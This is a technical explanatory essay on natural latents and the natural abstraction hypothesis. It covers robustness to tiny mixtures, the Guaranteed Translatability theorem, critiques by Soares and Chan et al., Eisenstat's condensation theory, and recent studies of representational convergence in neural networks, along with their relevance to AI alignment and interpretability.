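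### Agents that almost agree

All these results tolerate errors in mediation and redundancy, but the guarantee that Alice and Bob share a concept also assumes that they assign exactly the same probabilities to the observables. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from June 2024, gives an example in which the guarantee fails when that assumption is relaxed slightly.

A million random bits, X1, go into a communication channel and a million bits, X2, come out. If the channel works, X2 is a perfect copy of X1. If it is broken, X2 is unrelated noise. Alice assigns probability 2^−50 to the channel being broken, while Bob assigns probability 2^−50 to it working. The KL divergence between their distributions is about 50 bits in either direction, which is small compared with the million bits in each observable.

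X1 is a natural latent for Alice. It mediates exactly, and the chance of a broken channel adds a redundancy error of about 10^6 × 2^−50 bits, less than a billionth of a bit. A constant is a natural latent for Bob, with a mediation error of about the same size. Yet Alice's latent contains a million bits of information about the observables, and Bob's contains none.

With n bits and a mixing probability of 2^−k, the errors are about n × 2^−k and the divergence is about k bits, while the latents differ by n bits. If n = 2^(k/2), the errors approach zero as k grows, but the difference between the latents grows exponentially. A small KL divergence between agents' predictions therefore does not guarantee that their natural latents have nearly the same content.

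Several readers doubted that this is a defect. Fifty bits correspond to odds of about 10^15 to one, and Alice and Bob disagree about whether the channel works at all. A short paper that reports a decisive experiment can change the concepts of a whole field, so perhaps two agents that disagree this much should have different concepts. Another reader suggested that a realistic agent would keep one set of concepts for a working channel and another for a broken one, and weigh the two hypotheses. The example does not resemble two agents that have learned from similar data, but it shows that KL divergence alone is the wrong test of whether two agents agree closely enough.

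A July 2024 addition to the post gives a partial fix. Each agent builds a latent by redrawing every observable from its probabilities given the others. In the channel example, Alice's redrawn values are almost always copies and Bob's are almost always noise, so the latents still differ in content by about a million bits. But the agents now agree, to within about 100 bits on average, on what a given value of the latent implies about the observables. The general bound grows with the number of observables, which again favours using only a few.

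In August 2024 Wentworth and Lorell asked when one latent is natural for several distributions at once. Suppose a trading firm averages several models of share prices, and some "market factor" is a natural latent for the average. If the factor stays natural however the firm weights the models, it must be natural for each model separately, since the firm could put all the weight on one of them. Wentworth and Lorell proved that a weaker condition is enough, namely that small changes in the weights leave the errors unchanged to first order. The error for each model is then at most the error for the average divided by that model's weight.

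Alice's latent fails this condition because its redundancy error rises steeply as the broken channel gains weight. The bound also becomes weak for unlikely hypotheses. In Alice's case, dividing the redundancy error by 2^−50, the weight of the broken channel, gives a million bits, which is exactly the error her latent has when the channel is broken. An agent can use the theorem to recognise fragile latents like hers, but the theorem does not imply that two agents with slightly different predictions will settle on the same robust latent. In September 2025 Wentworth and Lorell still had no general result of that kind.

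## What mediation contributes to the natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis makes one claim about the physical world and another about minds. The first, as stated in LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction*, is that the information about a system that matters far away is usually much smaller than the system itself and corresponds to the concepts people ordinarily use. The second is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same concepts. For example, almost any observer across a room from a rotating gear would care about its speed, but none would care about the thermal motion of its atoms. Wentworth argues in the slides *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that science could not work as it does unless the information that matters far away often had a small summary.

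The hypothesis matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. People care about things like music and their families, and nobody can specify these atom by atom. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) proposes to understand abstraction well enough to interpret an AI's internals reliably, look through its concepts for a good target, and redirect its search towards that target. The plan works only if the AI has the relevant concept. In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) note that in the luckiest case human values are natural, so even simple methods might succeed. If only everyday concepts are natural, interpretability still becomes easier. If the hypothesis is false, developers may have to train AI systems to use human concepts.

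### The Guaranteed Translatability theorem

Mediation is an assumption in a theorem that Wentworth and Lorell call Guaranteed Translatability. In the theorem, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X1 and X2, and each has a latent that mediates between X1 and X2. Alice knows nothing else about Bob's latent. Under these conditions, she can be certain that her latent ΛA is a function of his latent ΛB if and only if ΛA is natural.

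The "if" direction is the minimality of natural latents, which means that any mediator Bob uses determines Alice's latent with an error of at most his mediation error plus twice her redundancy error.

The "only if" direction holds because Bob may be using a copy of X1 or a copy of X2. Alice's guarantee has to cover both cases, so her latent must be a redund as well as a mediator. If Alice can tolerate up to δ bits of uncertainty whatever Bob uses, the same argument limits each of her redundancy errors to δ.

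This direction depends on Alice needing a guarantee that holds for every mediator Bob might use. If they both happened to use a transcript of the first batch of die rolls, they could translate perfectly, but Alice could not have known in advance that Bob would use it. The theorem also has to assume that Alice's latent mediates. Translatability alone would not make her latent informative, since a constant is a function of anything Bob might use.

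In the "if" direction, therefore, Alice's latent must be redundant, while Bob's need only mediate and may contain any amount of further detail. In the alignment case, people are in Alice's position and the AI is in Bob's. People can choose which of their concepts to point to and can check whether those concepts are redundant. They cannot choose the AI's internal variables, but the theorem requires only that those variables mediate. One reader of the paper noted that, as a result, people could in principle read their concept from an AI's latent even if the AI makes observations that people never see.

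Bob's mediation error has to be small compared with the information in the concept Alice cares about, which is stricter than being small compared with all the information the observables share. Suppose X1 and X2 have 1,000 random bits in common, and Bob's latent records 999 of them. His mediation error is one bit, a thousandth of the shared information, but if Alice's concept is the missing bit, his latent contains no information about it.

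### Why an unknown mind might mediate

Nobody designs the internal variables of a neural network to explain how the data interact, as a human modeller would, but prediction supplies another reason for them to mediate. Suppose a system reads X1, keeps a memory S of it, and then makes the best possible prediction of X2 from S alone. Compared with a system that remembers all of X1, its extra loss in bits is

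H(X2|S) − H(X2|X1) = I(X1;X2|S).

The right-hand side is the mediation error of S. Therefore, if a system predicts as well from its memory as it could from the full data, its memory contains a mediator.

A copy of X1 also satisfies the mediation condition, so something else must lead a system to a concept that others share. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that limited bandwidth could do this. A natural latent is the smallest mediator, so they expect a system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel to represent it. A natural latent is also the largest redund, so they expect a system that must not depend on any single input to track it too. They offer both arguments as intuitions, without proof.

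The bandwidth argument works best when an exact natural latent exists. In the four-by-four probability table from the previous section, the smallest memory of X1 that keeps all its information about X2 is the name of the block, which takes 0.97 bits instead of the 1.92 bits in X1. But for two batches of 1,000 coin flips, the smallest memory of the first batch that keeps all its information about the second is the exact number of heads. That count takes about 10 bits, although the batches share only 3.9 bits of information, and it can't be determined from the second batch. A system with less capacity has to round the count, and how coarsely it rounds depends on its own limits. A large network with spare capacity has less need to round.

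A proof would need what Wentworth calls a selection theorem, a result showing that systems under a given pressure develop a given property. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that no selection theorem supported any form of the claim that minds converge. The bandwidth argument outlines a form such a theorem might take.

### Objections to the assumptions

The theorem assumes that the agents make identical predictions about X1 and X2, though they can disagree about everything else. An AI may predict much better than people do, so this assumption may fail. Physics sometimes makes their predictions agree anyway. *The Plan − 2025 Update* explains that in a gas, every collision multiplies an observer's uncertainty about the molecules, so after a short time even a superintelligence can predict little beyond what follows from the energy, the volume and the number of particles. Trees and windows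 are not at equilibrium, so an AI has more room to predict them better than people do.

*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* showed that near agreement is not enough in general. The framework's developers reply that it is enough in a second version of the theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* introduces the problem through two idealised learners, a customer and a bartender, who agree on which drinks count as a certain kind after the customer points at one.

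The agents must also agree on how to divide the world into observables. Chan and colleagues imagine two particles that are always on the same side of a line, so both positions contain the information about which side that is. A physicist could equally describe the particles by their centre of mass and the distance between them, and then only the centre of mass contains that information. In the Gaussian pair from the previous section, which has a correlation of 0.9, the two measurements share 1.2 bits, but if they have equal variance, their sum and difference share none.

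Wentworth replies that physics acts locally in space and time, which strongly favours one way of dividing the world. An agent's senses do not by default deliver variables that mix five distant patches of space. How an agent encodes each patch does not matter, since relabelling the values of X1 leaves every mutual information unchanged. One critic answers that a centre of mass is a reasonable variable, and that many small local changes of description can add up to a global one. Locality is a good answer for chunks of gas, but it gives less guidance for observables such as questionnaire answers.

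The theorem does not cover concepts that the data do not determine. If neither of two video recordings of a smile shows whether it was sincere, sincerity is not a redund over the recordings, however well an AI's latent mediates between them. A reader raised this problem about things people value, and a reply on the paper's behalf accepted it. Richer observables help only if they settle the question. A commenter on *The Plan − 2025 Update* made a related objection, that concepts such as love and humour may depend on the architecture of the human mind. An AI that predicts human behaviour well might still need variables for these concepts, but the theorem guarantees this only where two separate observations each reveal the concept.

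The most serious difficulty for interpretability is that information theory does not account for how hard something is to compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of a one-way permutation, a scrambling function that is easy to compute and practically impossible to reverse. The scrambled output has all the information in the input, so a scrambled copy of X1 mediates exactly as well as X1 does. If Bob's latent is such a copy, Alice's concept is a function of it, but she cannot feasibly compute that function. Ordinary detail is less of an obstacle, since one can average over a complete record of molecules to get a temperature. Wentworth agreed with this criticism and made representation his main focus in 2023. *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists it among the next problems, because natural latents specify what information has to pass between parts of the world but mostly do not specify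 its form.

### Which of the 2023 criticisms still apply

Both well-known critiques of Wentworth's programme appeared in 2023, before he and Lorell published natural latents that December. Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, focused on a theorem about repeated resampling. Roughly, the theorem is that if you know the quantities that stay the same when each variable is redrawn given the others, the rest of the system gives no information about variables far enough along an infinite sequence. This was an early form of mediation, but Soares found that it held only for infinitely many variables and implied nothing about finite cases. He objected that a theory of windows has to work for the finite number of windows that exist.

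Chan and colleagues made the same complaint about the Telephone Theorem, which implies that information passed along an endless chain is eventually either perfectly conserved or lost. A gear's speed matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance doesn't capture its relevance nearby. Natural latents largely avoid this problem because their bounds hold for two observables and quantify the error.

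Soares also argued that Wentworth's theorems assumed that small summaries exist instead of explaining why they do, and Wentworth conceded the gap. Soares was discussing a different theorem, about the form of probability distributions that have such summaries, but his point also applies to the newer work. An exact natural latent has as much entropy as the observables share, so it is small only if distant parts of the world share little compared with what each contains. That is a fact about physics that mediation does not explain.

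Soares also suspected that a definition loose enough to include windows would admit a vast number of natural abstractions, and that a mind's architecture, training and goals would determine which ones it used. The translatability theorem does not settle this, because it applies to each pair of observables separately and does not determine which pairs a mind models. Chan and colleagues added that the mathematics defined all the redundant information at once, without separating it into individual concepts. A natural latent over patches of a gear likewise combines the gear's speed and temperature into one variable.

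### Condensation: many latents instead of one

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, published in 2025, allows different latents to serve different groups of observables. Abram Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains it with an information desk, where questions correspond to observables and notebooks to latents. Clerks tag each notebook with the questions it helps to answer, and for any set of questions they fetch every notebook with a matching tag. To keep the fetched pile small, they put material needed for two questions in one notebook with both tags, so that they never fetch it twice.

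In the probabilistic version, the latents that contribute to an observable must together determine it. The score for a group of observables is the total entropy of the latents that contribute to any of them, where each latent's entropy is conditional on the latents that contribute to a larger group containing its own. This score is at least the joint entropy of the observables. A condensation is perfect if the score equals the joint entropy for every group, and has error ε if the score never exceeds the joint entropy by more than ε.

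For example, points might fall into four clusters of the same shape, arranged in two pairs. A natural latent over all the points could include the shared shape but not the centre of any one cluster, because that centre cannot be determined from points in the other clusters. But without the centres, points in the same cluster remain dependent given the latent, so mediation fails. A condensation has one latent for the shape, one for each pair's location and one for each cluster's centre.

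A mathematical comparison from March 2026 connects the two theories. It proves that, for any group of observables in a condensation with error ε, all the latents that contribute to at least two of them together mediate between the observables with an error of at most ε. If these shared latents left more dependence between the observables, the latents private to each observable would have to repeat information, which would raise the score by the same amount.

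The collection satisfies redundancy only weakly, since determining it may require all but one of the observables. It becomes fully a natural latent when the group has almost no finer structure, such as clusters. Conversely, a natural latent with error ε gives a condensation with error at most 2ε, in which all the observables share one latent and each has its own remainder.

Condensation has its own agreement theorem. If two agents have perfect condensations, then for each group of observables, one agent's latent for that group, together with its latents for all larger groups containing it, determines the other agent's latent for the same group. The result for exact natural latents is the special case with one shared latent. However, condensation does not separate a gear's speed from its temperature, because both help describe every patch and so belong to the same latent.

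The strict conditions often fail. Demski notes that some sets of observables don't have even an approximately perfect condensation, and that the theory of condensation, like natural latents, does not account for how much computation is needed. Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) examines a random walk, in which a particle moves one step left or right at each moment. Its position at any moment mediates exactly between its past and its future. One agent might split the walk at its midpoint and keep subdividing, while another splits it at different points. Both have exact mediators, but their latents do not match one to one. Eisenstat expects each of one agent's variables to be nearly determined by a few of the other's, which would be a weaker shared understanding than natural latents provide.

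### Evidence from neural networks

Wentworth and Lorell argue that convergence is already the usual outcome. Their evidence is that babies learn words from a handful of examples, neural networks contain apparent representations of human concepts, and engineers can merge separately trained networks. They also cite Huh and colleagues (2024), who proposed that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world (the Platonic Representation Hypothesis).

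Later studies differ on how much converges. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can score as more similar just because of their size. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent global convergence disappeared. Networks still tended to place the same items close together, but not at the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (September 2026) found that similarity in the relations between items extends to the global structure even after correction, and generally grows with model capacity. This similarity weakened substantially under stricter tests that compare distances directly.

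*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to. It also notes that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only when researchers measure similarity by shared neighbours. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) is closer to the framework's mathematics because it uses the mutual information between distances in one network's representation and distances in another's.

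All four papers measure similarity rather than mediation, and how similar two representations are doesn't determine whether either one mediates. Two networks that both record the same 999 of 1,000 shared bits have identical representations, but neither mediates exactly. Alice's rounded die bias and Bob's transcript look very different, but both mediate well, and his transcript determines her rounded bias. High similarity between networks is therefore weak evidence for the condition that the translatability theorem places on an unknown mind.

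Other work in machine learning uses conditional independence without testing whether networks converge. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) assumes that the context and the next word are independent given the text's underlying concepts, and that the context almost determines those concepts. From these assumptions, it proves that a language model's internal representation is approximately a linear mixture of terms for the individual concepts. The first assumption is mediation. The second is redundancy on one side only, since a single next word need not reveal the concepts.

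*HiMaCon* (2025), a robot-learning paper, estimates conditional mutual information with a neural network, using the identity

I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X,Y;Z) − I(X;Z) − I(Y;Z).

The mediation error of a network's internal state is the conditional mutual information between two observables, X1 and X2, given that state. The state should be computed from only one of the observables, say X1, because conditioning on a state computed from both can make them dependent, as conditioning on the number of heads does for two independent coin flips. Researchers could also estimate the error by training one predictor of X2 on the state and another on all of X1, then taking the difference in their losses. This estimate is reliable only if both predictors are close to optimal.
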